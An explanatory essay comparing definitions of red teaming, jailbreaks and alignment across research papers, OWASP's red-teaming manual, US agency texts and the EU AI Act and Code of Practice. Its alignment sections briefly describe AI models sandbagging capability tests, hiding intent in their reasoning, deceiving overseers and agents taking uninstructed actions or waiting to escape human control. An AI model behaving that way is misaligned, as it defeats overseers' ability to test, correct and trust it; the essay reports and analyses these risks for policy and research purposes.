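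By 2025, Microsoft had tested more than 100 AI products. Its paper *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes red teaming as emulating real-world attacks on whole systems, which goes beyond safety benchmarks for models.

This definition leaves out harm that needs no attacker, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose to a patient who asks an honest question about a medicine. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* answers a related objection, that AI is so unlike other software that security methods would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. It argues that attackers will exploit the AI and the software together, however much the two differ. That is a good answer where there is an attacker, but it doesn't address cases like the patient's. The paper does include psychological harm among the risks a team might cover, and advises teams to consult psychologists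 about it, so even this side doesn't limit red teaming strictly to break-ins.

After the DEF CON event of August 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wanted a shared definition of red teaming that covered both security and safety, by which it meant reducing harm from misuse or malfunction. It objected that getting a chatbot to misbehave through prompts is closer to stress testing than to security red teaming. A definition based on prompts also ignores model theft and all the AI systems that don't take written instructions.

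The US definitions are broader, and there is a good case for that. Nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose model might fail, so a strict rule about method could exclude the test that would have found the next problem. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They accept that red teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea", a loose heading for many kinds of evaluation.

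The same researchers made the best-known criticism of the broad term. They argue that red teaming comes close to "security theater" (measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them) when companies or officials offer it as the answer to every worry about a model. Because the term is so loose, a company can announce that it has red-teamed a model without committing itself to any particular test, and the exercise can become a rubber stamp. CSET similarly warned regulators that a legal requirement to red-team would be wide open to interpretation without a common definition.

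A defender of the broad term could blame announcements that omit details of the testing, rather than the term itself. "Medical examination" is just as broad, but a patient can ask what the doctor examined. This defence holds only if testers publish such details, and no standard required them to when Feffer and colleagues looked. They propose that every report state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developers did about the findings and what other tests the model went through. Companies seem to want more guidance too, since even firms with experience of red teaming asked NIST for it when the agency invited public comments.

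In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the term "red teaming" to cover social harms and include public participation. They interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. Their central argument is that someone has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can search for one, and that a company's employees should not decide this alone.

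One of their examples is the February 2024 dispute over Google's Gemini, which produced images of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. The usual explanation was that Google had been adding words about diversity to users' prompts without telling them, so that a request for pictures of chief executives would not return only white men. Some people thought a model's output should not repeat historical bias, while others objected to the correction itself. More skilful red teamers could not have settled this disagreement about what the model should produce.

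Singh and colleagues also object that the public can judge systems only after companies have built them. Majumdar and colleagues take this objection furthest, distinguishing "micro-level" red teaming, which tests the model, from "macro-level" red teaming, which follows the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the design stage, for instance, a red team would ask how people might come to rely on the system too much. The two works are not independent, because two of the three people on Majumdar's team belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, the nonprofit that co-produced the report by Singh and colleagues.

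The interviews in China support part of this complaint. Ren and colleagues found that red teamers rarely drew on research about users and gave vague, inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. One named teenagers, and another named only customers of the company's shopping platform.

But members of the public at live events have little time, so they tend towards harms that are easy to provoke. To study social effects, Feffer and colleagues would use audits and impact assessments alongside red teaming instead of stretching the term to cover everything. Singh and colleagues define their version of red teaming by a "critical thinking mindset" rather than a set of methods. A hospital could hardly check whether a supplier had that mindset, though it could check whether the supplier followed a method.

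Part of the disagreement comes from the word "adversarial". Singh and colleagues note that testers sometimes use it for malicious acts, such as breaking into a system, and sometimes for any test under extreme or unexpected conditions, including tests for bias or factual mistakes. A company that reports "adversarial testing", a phrase also used in EU law, may mean either.

### OWASP's manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, combines a broad idea of failure with a procedure from computer security. It covers the security, safety and robustness of generative AI, including models, finished applications, systems that handle images or sound, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An earlier OWASP guide (2025) already ranged from weaknesses in a model to faults in how a product connects the model to other software.

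The manual divides red teaming into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, described what each phase involved in the draft that was open for comment in July:

1. **Planning:** the team sets its objectives, brings together people with the right skills and agrees rules of engagement.
2. **Reconnaissance:** testers learn what they can about the target's design, behaviour and defences.
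3. **Attack surface mapping:** they chart every point at which somebody could reach or influence the system.
4. **Exploitation:** they carry out attacks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection.
5. **Persistence:** they check whether a successful attack outlasts a single chat, and whether it can push the system into actions it should not take.
6. **Impact assessment:** they work out what data was exposed and how serious the consequences are.
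7. **Reporting:** they score the results in a way that others can reproduce, with measures such as the attack success rate.
8. **Remediation:** they pair each confirmed attack with a way of detecting it, and add the attack to the routine tests for later versions.

Jailbreaking is one technique in the fourth phase, so a company that tries a thousand jailbreaks on its model and counts the successes has done only a small part of what OWASP describes. The early phases include the planning and scanning that were missing from the 99 AI papers.

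Including remediation in red teaming, however, departs from the traditional division of labour, in which a blue team handles the defence. In practice, several of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed both attacked systems and recommended repairs.

The manual is less useful to those who want red teaming to begin earlier. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* project lists bias and user trust as concerns alongside security vulnerabilities. But the phases assume a system already exists to investigate and attack, so Majumdar's question of whether a problem needs AI at all has no obvious place in them.

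OWASP's guidance is voluntary. It is useful to buyers because a supplier who claims to have followed it should be able to produce something from each phase, such as the rules of engagement or the map of the system.

### One test programme

Imagine the company selling the hospital its chatbot invites 40 nurses and patients to try the finished product over two weekends before launch. They work through a list of topics that the developers helped write, ask questions as they normally would, and mark answers that seem wrong, insulting or frightening. Nobody tries to trick the chatbot or break into anything. The developers fix what they can, and the company announces that it has red-teamed its product.

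| Definition | Is this red teaming? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Yes | It is a structured search for flaws, and adversarial methods are optional |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Yes | The definition doesn't mention adversarial methods |
| NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev and colleagues) | Yes | Adversarial methods are only "often" part of it |
| NIST's older *red team* entry | No | Nobody attacks the organisation's security |
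| *From Firewalls to Frontiers* | No | Nobody imitates an attacker |
| *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* | No | The testers use the whole product but don't emulate an attack |
| CSET's proposal | In part | It covers safety but not security |
| The "big tent" of Feffer and colleagues | Yes | They would also want a report on the resources, results and fixes |
| Singh and colleagues | In part | The public takes part, but only after the company has built the product |
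| Majumdar and colleagues | In part | The testing covers one late stage out of seven |
| OWASP's manual | In part | There is some planning and repair, but no exploitation |

Suppose the company also hires a security firm, which follows OWASP's eight phases and spends a month trying to reach patient records through the chatbot. The combined programme would satisfy every definition in the table except those of Singh and Majumdar, who want scrutiny to start before the product exists. If the company then dropped the nurses and patients, the security firm's work alone would still meet more of the definitions than the two weekends of testing did, but it might miss dangerous answers the chatbot gives to people who ask ordinary questions about their medicine.

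## What does "alignment" mean?

Alignment is a relation between two things, whereas jailbreaks and red-team exercises are events, whose records people can examine together even if they define the terms differently. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that anyone who uses the word "alignment" has to specify what must match what. People who write about AI commonly do this in four different ways.

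### Four common senses

The narrowest sense of alignment concerns what an AI is trying to do. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". People now usually call this intent alignment. Christiano compares such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they think the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, he still counts the assistant as aligned because they were trying to do what the operator wanted. Learning more about the operator's tastes would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

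Christiano admitted that this definition was "extremely imprecise". It's unclear what it means for a program to try to do something. He thinks it's a mistake to assume that a model tries to do whatever its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people don't generally aim to have as many children as they can. He considered "what H wants" even harder to define than "trying".

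Other people call an AI aligned if it has good values. David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, discusses this sense in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (2026). Nobody expects a translation app to share their values, because it only has to translate on request. But someone who gives an AI agent control of their affairs might find that its values differ somewhat from their own and be unable to take back control.

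Krueger contrasts value alignment with "intent alignment", which he defines as the AI behaving as intended. Christiano defines intent alignment slightly differently, so the assistant who buys the wrong fruit is intent-aligned by his definition but not by Krueger's. Even this more specific term therefore needs a definition wherever it is used.

In a broad sense, alignment is the whole problem of keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Krueger recalls that people used the word for this problem, for any technical work on it and for the community of researchers who worried about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an even broader early definition, covering all research into developing advanced AI so that running it leads to good outcomes. Locking a dangerous AI inside a secure computer could count as alignment work under such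 a definition. Christiano explicitly excludes it because it doesn't change what the AI is trying to do.

Companies mostly use "alignment" to mean getting a model to behave as its developer wants. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a 2026 forum post, describes this industry sense as having AIs that are "empirically doing approximately what you ask them to do". Jha and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, described models that give untruthful, toxic or unhelpful answers as "not aligned with their users".

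Suppose a hospital's managers tell its chatbot to talk patients out of expensive treatments, and the chatbot does so skilfully. It is aligned with the managers' intent, and it is aligned in the industry sense if the developer wants it to obey customers such as the hospital. Most people would say its values are bad. Its behaviour is almost no evidence about whether more powerful AI will cause a catastrophe.

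### How the word widened

Krueger traces the change in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. Around 2015, researchers who feared that AI might cause human extinction adopted the term "AI safety". He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with familiar problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Around the same time, some of them began to use "AI alignment" specifically for the problem of stopping a superintelligent AI from going rogue. In his 2021 PhD thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had become the more popular term and was more specific to the risk of extinction. The two terms have since swapped connotations, and a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff."

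Krueger attributes much of the change to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next piece of text. If a user typed a list that paired "strawberry" with "fraise" and "orange" with "orange", and ended it with "apple", the model would probably add "pomme". But it didn't follow instructions, so people had to find clever ways to set up each task. Alignment techniques turned it into a product that anyone could use. Researchers who had dismissed alignment as nonsense now needed it for their work. The word had meant getting AI to want to do what people want, but they began to use it for getting language models to do what people want. Krueger points out that a model can fail to do what its user wants simply because it lacks the skill.

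People who disliked the change noticed it early. The October 2022 forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* preferred "alignment" to "safety" but said the word was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and might soon need replacing.

Participants in these debates often appeal to the original meaning of "alignment", and the word's history gives some support to almost everyone. According to *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, the term originally referred to building minds that would remain safe even if they became far more capable than humans. Jha and colleagues also find that the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in work on that kind of risk. But Russell and MIRI already differed slightly over the word's meaning, and Shapiro and Shachter had used "value alignment" in 2002. Christiano also changed his usage. He had earlier used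 "the alignment problem" for building AI that shares human values, and had treated his narrower problem as part of "the AI control problem".

The ambiguity matters more now that some researchers think alignment is going well. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. It also reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Someone who hears only that "alignment is going well" can't tell whether chatbots have become more obedient or researchers have found a way to make superintelligence safe.

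### One word or several?

*“AI Alignment” is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, another forum post, proposes splitting the term into two. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its creator or user intends, whether or not that is good, and "goalcraft" would mean working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. In the writer's informal Twitter polls, people split about evenly between the two meanings. The post compares alignment to an imaginary field, "Gud Car Studies", which lumps together the engineers who design engines and the computer scientists who work on navigation. It argues that researchers drift towards aimability because they can show progress on a metric and publish a paper, and that goalcraft gets less attention because it doesn't have a name.

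The car comparison holds only if the two problems are independent, and they might not be. If a training method can instil some goals easily and others hardly at all, the people choosing the goals need to know a lot about the method.

*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* draws a different distinction, between aligning current AI products and aligning a superintelligence. Product alignment suits AI companies because it draws on skills they already have, makes models more useful straight away, and they can test it by experiment. Superintelligence alignment has to work on a system that may understand the experiment and fake the data. The post sets a demanding standard for the latter, under which a system isn't aligned in the original sense if somebody can use it to write code that jailbreaks other models and gets them to do dangerous AI research.

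A reader objected that this standard was unreasonable because a well-meaning model might write a jailbreak for people who said they were safety researchers and needed it to build a defence. Another reader argued that how much a model must withstand depends on the society around it, since governments could watch for dangerous AI projects as they watch for nuclear weapons. If so, nobody can tell whether a model is aligned enough by examining the model alone. Krueger thinks the real question is "how aligned is aligned enough?" and says nobody knows the answer.

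Krueger's main complaint is that confusion about the word "alignment" makes the situation look better than it is. For example, people confuse alignment with what he calls assurance, the ability to tell whether an AI is aligned. He argues that when a company says its model is aligned, it means only that the model seems to the company to be aligned. People also forget that current techniques may fail on much more capable systems. And they assume that alignment would be enough to prevent disaster, although an AI could be perfectly aligned with a company that cares only about profit, or with someone planning a coup.

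He is probably right about most public claims of success, but the ambiguity can also make failures sound worse than they are. In the industry sense, a chatbot that gets a sum wrong or insults a customer is "misaligned". A newspaper reader who knows the word from discussions of rogue superintelligence could think the chatbot has hostile goals.

There is also a case for keeping "alignment" as one broad term. "Ethics" is still a useful name for a field, even though it covers everything from the meaning of moral language to the allocation of donor organs. A broad term also keeps attention on whether things turn out well, which is what most people care about, whereas researchers can solve a narrow problem without making anyone safer. Christiano replied in the forum debates that if alignment includes everything that helps advanced AI turn out well, nearly everyone in AI can claim to work on it,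 including people who only make models more capable.

Replacement terms have had problems too. Krueger notes that researchers popularised "AI existential safety" after "AI safety" became too vague. *Don't call it AI Alignment* argues that the problem is more about control than alignment, and recommends "AI safety" instead. But Krueger says that the Trump administration and technology interests have since used that label to dismiss a wide range of concerns, which led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security". Ngo (2026) is more pessimistic. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* lists "alignment research", along with "scheming" and "AGI timelines", among concepts so vague or confused that they make it hard to think clearly about advanced AI.

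Using "alignment" broadly does little harm in the name of a field or conference track, because nobody relies on it there to judge a product. But a claim that a particular model is aligned, in this broad sense, omits the information a buyer or regulator most needs.

### Three ideals that may conflict

Jha and colleagues argue that different senses of alignment can require incompatible things of the same researcher. They separate three ideals.

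| Ideal | What has to match | What it has to match | When a system is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Behaviour that people can measure locally | The developer's intentions | Its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible |
| Social Judiciousness | The AI in use, in a realistic setting | An outside standard of what is good for society | Its outputs create, continue or worsen harmful social trends |
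| Takeover Avoidance | What a very advanced AI steers the world towards | Any target that doesn't involve taking over | It steers the world towards undesirable results |

Jha and colleagues list three senses of "alignment" and acknowledge that the list isn't complete. Task Reliability is the sense used in industry, and Takeover Avoidance is close to the problem of avoiding catastrophe. Social Judiciousness covers concerns such as misinformation, inequality and addictive recommendation systems, which the people who raise them don't always call "alignment". Christiano's intent alignment doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. In his example, a well-meaning assistant who buys the wrong fruit is intent-aligned but fails at Task Reliability. Such an assistant might also be aligned with an operator who wants to take over the world.

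Their first argument for conflict depends on threat models, by which they mean sources of possible harm. In security, the term usually has a narrower meaning that specifies an attacker. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a police force relies on a system that has learned crude or biased associations from its data. Others come from a competent system pursuing the wrong goal. A takeover would always be the second kind, because an incompetent AI could not carry one out.

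Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same improvement is good. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state invented facts with confidence. Researchers who worry about misinformation want to reduce this. Those who worry about AI takeover may object unless the improvement comes with specific countermeasures, because they fear that a more competent model with hostile goals would be better at deceiving its overseers. Such a model might, for example, "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

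The second argument distinguishes "positive" alignment, which lists what an AI should do, from "negative" alignment, which lists what it should not. A developer can easily check whether a model does a fixed task well, but can't list every way it might do harm. Jha and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more often than GPT-4.5, to show that training for better mathematics scores can come with more hallucination. A recommendation system can also fully succeed at getting people to click while making them addicted or politically polarised.

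Jha and colleagues add that the two kinds of alignment are logically the same. Let D(a) mean that the AI does action a, and W(a) mean that its developers want it to. They write positive alignment as "for every a, if D(a) then W(a)", and negative alignment as "for every a, if not W(a) then not D(a)". These statements are equivalent, so Jha and colleagues conclude that the difference must come from which actions people check. But their formula for positive alignment requires only that the AI do nothing unwanted. "The AI does what we want" is more naturally written as "for every a, if W(a) then D(a)". A model that is switched off satisfies their formula but fails this one, so the distinction between positive and negative alignment is stronger than they suggest.

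### One training change under each sense

Suppose a developer tests the hospital's chatbot on 100 questions about medicines. It answers 90 correctly and invents answers to the other 10. The developer then trains it to say "I don't know" when it is unsure. On the same questions it now gives 88 correct answers, invents 2 and says "I don't know" to 10.

In the industry sense, whether alignment improved depends on what the developer wanted. Inventions fell from 10 to 2, but correct answers also fell, from 90 to 88. A developer who ranks models by correct answers would record a small loss in alignment, and one who counts inventions would record a large gain.

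The test results don't show whether the chatbot's intent has improved. If it was already trying to help and didn't realise that it was guessing, the training has improved its judgement, which Christiano doesn't count as alignment. If it was making up answers because it had learned to please people, the training may have changed what it is trying to do. The results would look the same in both cases. They don't show whether the chatbot has good values either, because a model with bad values can also admit that it doesn't know a dose.

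Under Social Judiciousness, the change is probably an improvement, since the chatbot will mislead fewer patients. Confirming this would require studying the hospital as well as the chatbot, because patients might trust the new version so much that they stop checking with a nurse. The 2 remaining inventions could then do more harm than the original 10.

Someone concerned about takeover would probably think a medicines chatbot has no direct effect on that risk. But if the developer used the same training on a much more capable model, that person might worry that the model had become better at judging its own abilities, which could help it deceive people if it had hostile goals. On Jha and colleagues' argument, that could count as a step backwards.

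### Where the argument is weakest

That last step can be challenged using the paper's own definitions. Under Takeover Avoidance, a system is misaligned if it steers the world towards undesirable results. Training a model to hallucinate less doesn't obviously change what it steers towards. It may make a misaligned model more dangerous without making it more misaligned. The hallucination example therefore shows a conflict, already known in the field, between making AI more capable and keeping it from taking over, but it doesn't clearly show a conflict between two kinds of alignment.

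Jha and colleagues don't measure the conflict either. They leave two questions for later experiments: how often reducing hallucination also increases abilities that would help a model to deceive, and whether a model that knows more about its own situation is better at sandbagging. They say researchers have to separate the concepts before designing such experiments. This is reasonable, but until someone does the experiments, we won't know whether the conflict is large or too small to matter.

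A better example is the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A developer can train a model so that this reasoning never looks offensive or alarming. Jha and colleagues cite research from March 2025 in which OpenAI warned that such training can cause a model to hide its intent. The training then brings the model's visible behaviour closer to what the developer wants but makes a dangerous goal harder to detect. This conflict doesn't depend on the model becoming more capable.

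Jha and colleagues also claim too much when they say that no single ideal can unite the three, because some interventions advance one and set back another. A drug may lower a patient's blood pressure but damage the kidneys, and doctors still have a single idea of health that includes both. Alignment could likewise be one ideal whose parts sometimes compete. Even then, Jha and colleagues would be right that anyone who reports progress should say which part has improved.

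They concede that some work serves all three ideals. Filtering harmful material out of training data may help prevent both social harm and takeover without making the model much less useful, and outside evaluations may help too. The examples of the recommendation system and the hidden reasoning support their narrower conclusion well: the ideals conflict in at least some cases, though how often this happens in practice is still unknown.

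### The five recommendations

The paper's abstract recommends that researchers do five things:

1. **Keep policy aims apart from scientific scope.** "Preventing gradual disempowerment", meaning a slow loss of human influence to AI, is a policy aim. It doesn't tell a researcher which property of a model to change.
2. **Acknowledge disagreements about method.** Some researchers distrust speculation about future AI, while others think it unavoidable.
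3. **Separate the ideal from the proxy.** A proxy is what an experiment actually measures in place of the ideal.
4. **Use more precise terms for harms and benefits, and for where they come from.** A face-recognition system that works badly on darker skin may need better training data, but better data won't stop someone from misusing it.
5. **Tell readers that the word has several meanings, especially readers without technical training.** Jha and colleagues' example is the EU AI Act, which mentions "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing their three ideals.

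The body of the paper also says that conferences should have separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of alignment research. Jha and colleagues support this by citing a 2025 study, which found that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own communities. Separate reviewers would know more about the papers they judge, but they might also make that division worse.

The advice about proxies is the most useful for checking safety claims. Nobody can yet test whether a superintelligent AI would try to take over, because none is available. Researchers therefore study present models and ask, for instance, whether the models seem to have preferences and whether those preferences are good. Jha and colleagues suggest calling this "preference alignment", so that a critic can accept the measurement while doubting that it is evidence about takeover. The alignment assessments in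 companies' system cards rely on proxies too. In the medicines test, the number of invented answers is a proxy, and the developer could report that it fell from 10 to 2 without using the word "alignment".

### What official texts use instead

US government documents do little to clarify what "alignment" means. NIST's 2025 catalogue of attacks defines jailbreaks and AI red teaming but appears to have no glossary entry for alignment. Its bibliography does include a 2023 paper on fine-tuning "aligned language models".

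NIST has another, much larger glossary, for trustworthy AI. *The Language of Trustworthy AI* (Atherton, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was compiled. In March 2023 the glossary had 511 terms. It allowed up to five definitions of each, and 218 had at least two. The compilers wanted to make readers aware of the different meanings in use and deliberately avoided choosing between them, so an entry for "alignment" wouldn't settle what the word means. Their own guide uses "alignment" in its ordinary sense, for agreement with existing international and industry standards.

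*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines something that people can observe more directly, an "SI control incident". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI. In such an incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies (explicit or implicit), controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the agents' task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action.

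An agent that makes an unauthorised payment on its own initiative could cause a control incident even if it was trying to help, in which case Christiano might still call it aligned. If an attacker used prompt injection to make the agent send the same payment, the agencies would treat the action as instructed, so it would not be the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that carries out its operator's harmful orders doesn't cause one either, however bad its values are.

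Investigators can apply this definition from records of what the agent did and what instructions it received, without first deciding what the agent wanted. They still have to judge which actions are "significant" and which policies were implicit. They also can't use the definition to detect a bad goal that an agent hasn't yet acted on. An agent waiting for a better opportunity to escape human control could have no control incidents on record.

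## What do laws require when they use these words?

The *EU AI Act* (2024) does not define "jailbreak", "red teaming" or "alignment", although the European Commission can fine AI developers who break it. As first enacted, Article 3 defined 68 terms, including "deep fake", "AI literacy" and "testing in real-world conditions", which means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that tries out a diagnostic tool on a hospital ward can therefore look up the legal definition of that trial, but if it also red-teams the tool, it will not find a definition of red teaming in the Act.

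### Where the AI Act uses them

"Jailbreak" does not appear in the Act. The nearest phrase is "the potential to remove guardrails", which *Recital 110* in the European Commission's online edition lists among the factors that influence how much risk a model poses. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles. The phrase sounds more like retraining a downloaded model than tricking a chatbot for one conversation, but it could cover both.

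"Red teaming" appears once, in brackets, in Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that a provider (whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) must draw up. For the most capable models, the documentation must include the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing (e.g. red teaming)", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XI*. Red teaming is therefore one kind of adversarial testing, but the annex doesn't specify which sense of "adversarial" it means.

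The same line of Annex XI mentions "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where alignment is something a developer does to a model. Recital 110 instead uses the word for a relation between a model and people, referring to problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". A provider could document every step of the alignment process and still have a model that ignores what people intend. The recital does not specify whose intent matters if, for example, a hospital's managers and its patients want different things from a chatbot.

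The EU AI Act's main testing duty is in Article 55, which applies only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". This roughly means the most advanced models, whose failures could harm society on a large scale. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". *Recital 114*, in the Commission's edition, adds that testing should happen particularly before a model first goes on the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent.

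The stated purpose partly defines what testing the law requires. An engineer who checks a chatbot's answers to 500 sums has red-teamed it under the three US government definitions, but has not met this duty because the test did not look for systemic risks. An engineer who spends an afternoon trying old tricks to obtain weapons advice has at least looked for the right kind of failure. Whether that is enough depends on what "state of the art" means.

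Article 55 would not help the hospital choose between two chatbots if both suppliers had built them on another company's model, because the duty would apply to that company.

### How the Code of Practice uses them

Providers can use the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. The glossary in its Safety and Security chapter defines some 35 terms, but not "jailbreak", "red teaming" or "alignment".

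| Word | AI Act, as enacted in 2024 | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Absent; Recital 110 mentions removing guardrails | An example of "adversarial pressure" that safeguards must withstand |
| Red teaming | An example of adversarial testing, in Annex XI | An example of a way to evaluate models, and separately a test of the company's own security |
| Alignment | A way of adapting a model, in Annex XI; a match with human intent, in Recital 110 | "Misalignment" with human intent and with human values, as two separate tendencies |

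The context partly makes up for the missing definition. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Because the drafters listed the two attacks separately, they probably meant "jailbreaking" in something like NIST's sense, which excludes retraining, rather than MITRE's, which includes it. The difference matters little here, because a provider has to consider both attacks.

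"Red-teaming" has two meanings in the same document. The measure on model evaluations lists it as one method, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. In an appendix on protecting models from theft, it means testing who can get into the company's networks and buildings. A provider that reports "frequent red-teaming" might have tested only its networks and buildings.

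The Code is more precise about alignment than the Act. It distinguishes alignment with intent from alignment with values, and lists hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance as further tendencies. It therefore lists simple mistakes, which the industry sense of "misaligned" includes, separately from misalignment.

### What the Code makes checkable

Although it doesn't define red teaming, the Code sets conditions for evaluations that somebody could check against records:

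- **Time:** at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Testers:** the team needs relevant expertise, which members can show with a PhD or three years' work in the field, for example.
- **Access:** testers should have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.
- **Independence:** outside evaluators must not depend on the provider financially or operationally, or be under its control.
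- **Samples:** the provider gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Two engineers testing for an afternoon would clearly not be enough. However, a provider does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. That search could be a public call open for 20 business days.

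Five samples may also reveal little. If 40 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, a random sample of five would contain no successful attack about 82 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and may need to do so to see what the provider's judge counted as a success.

The Code also requires evaluators to use strong "elicitation", meaning work that brings out everything a model can do, and to at least match the skill of the people who might misuse it. This gives the testing a threat model, but the provider writes the scenarios that determine who those people are, so one provider might imagine a lone amateur and another a well-funded group. The Code is far more specific about outsiders who might steal a model. It describes a team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million and attack infrastructure already in place.

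The most useful requirement for jailbreaks and alignment may be that each provider must tell the AI Office which principles its model should follow, which topics it should refuse and what its system prompt contains, though the requirement mentions neither term. An official who sees the model answer a question on a listed topic can then tell that its developer meant it to refuse. Officials can use the same document to judge whether the model is aligned in the companies' sense. But each provider writes its own list, so a company with a shorter list has fewer requirements to meet.

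The Code sets no pass mark, such as a maximum attack success rate. It defines "appropriate" safeguards as those "suitable and necessary" for managing systemic risk. Providers set their own risk tiers and must justify them to the AI Office. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

### Who settles the meaning

The provider decides first, when it plans its tests. The AI Office can then disagree, whether or not the provider signed the Code. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, according to the text of Article 55(2) reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX.

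A harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would carry more weight. A provider that met one would get a "presumption of conformity" with the duties the standard covered, so the Commission would have to show why that was not enough. Standards bodies are still preparing the AI standards. Article 56, in Springlex's copy of the original Act, also lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU.

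The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word and can cancel or change a fine. When a law leaves a term undefined, the court usually considers its everyday meaning, its context and the purpose of the rule. The everyday meaning of "red teaming" would not help the judges much, so they would probably rely on the purpose in Article 55. They could also consult the recitals, which create no duties but help courts and regulators interpret the articles, as the guide *Recitals* explains.

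### In force since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher.

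The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left these duties in place. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms that the amendments do not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. Their main effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, is a delay for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of a medical device. Most obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

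The amendments did give "red teaming" a new legal role. They ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* dates the bans from 2 December 2026. Somebody who tests whether a system can produce such material might break the law if the system does produce it. A recital in the compromise text of May 2026, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), therefore protects legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation activities" that check compliance with the ban on child abuse material, where national law allows a defence. The recital doesn't define red teaming, and a tester who relied on it would have to show a legitimate purpose rather than just call the work red teaming.

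The same text describes something very like a jailbreak without using the word. Providers' safeguards must take account of foreseeable "circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". This covers a user who gets round a filter by rewording a request, but probably not one who retrains the model. This wording is easier to apply than "jailbreak" would have been, although officials will still have to decide which modifications are significant.

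The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The companies can answer such questions without agreeing on what "alignment" means.

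### State laws in the United States

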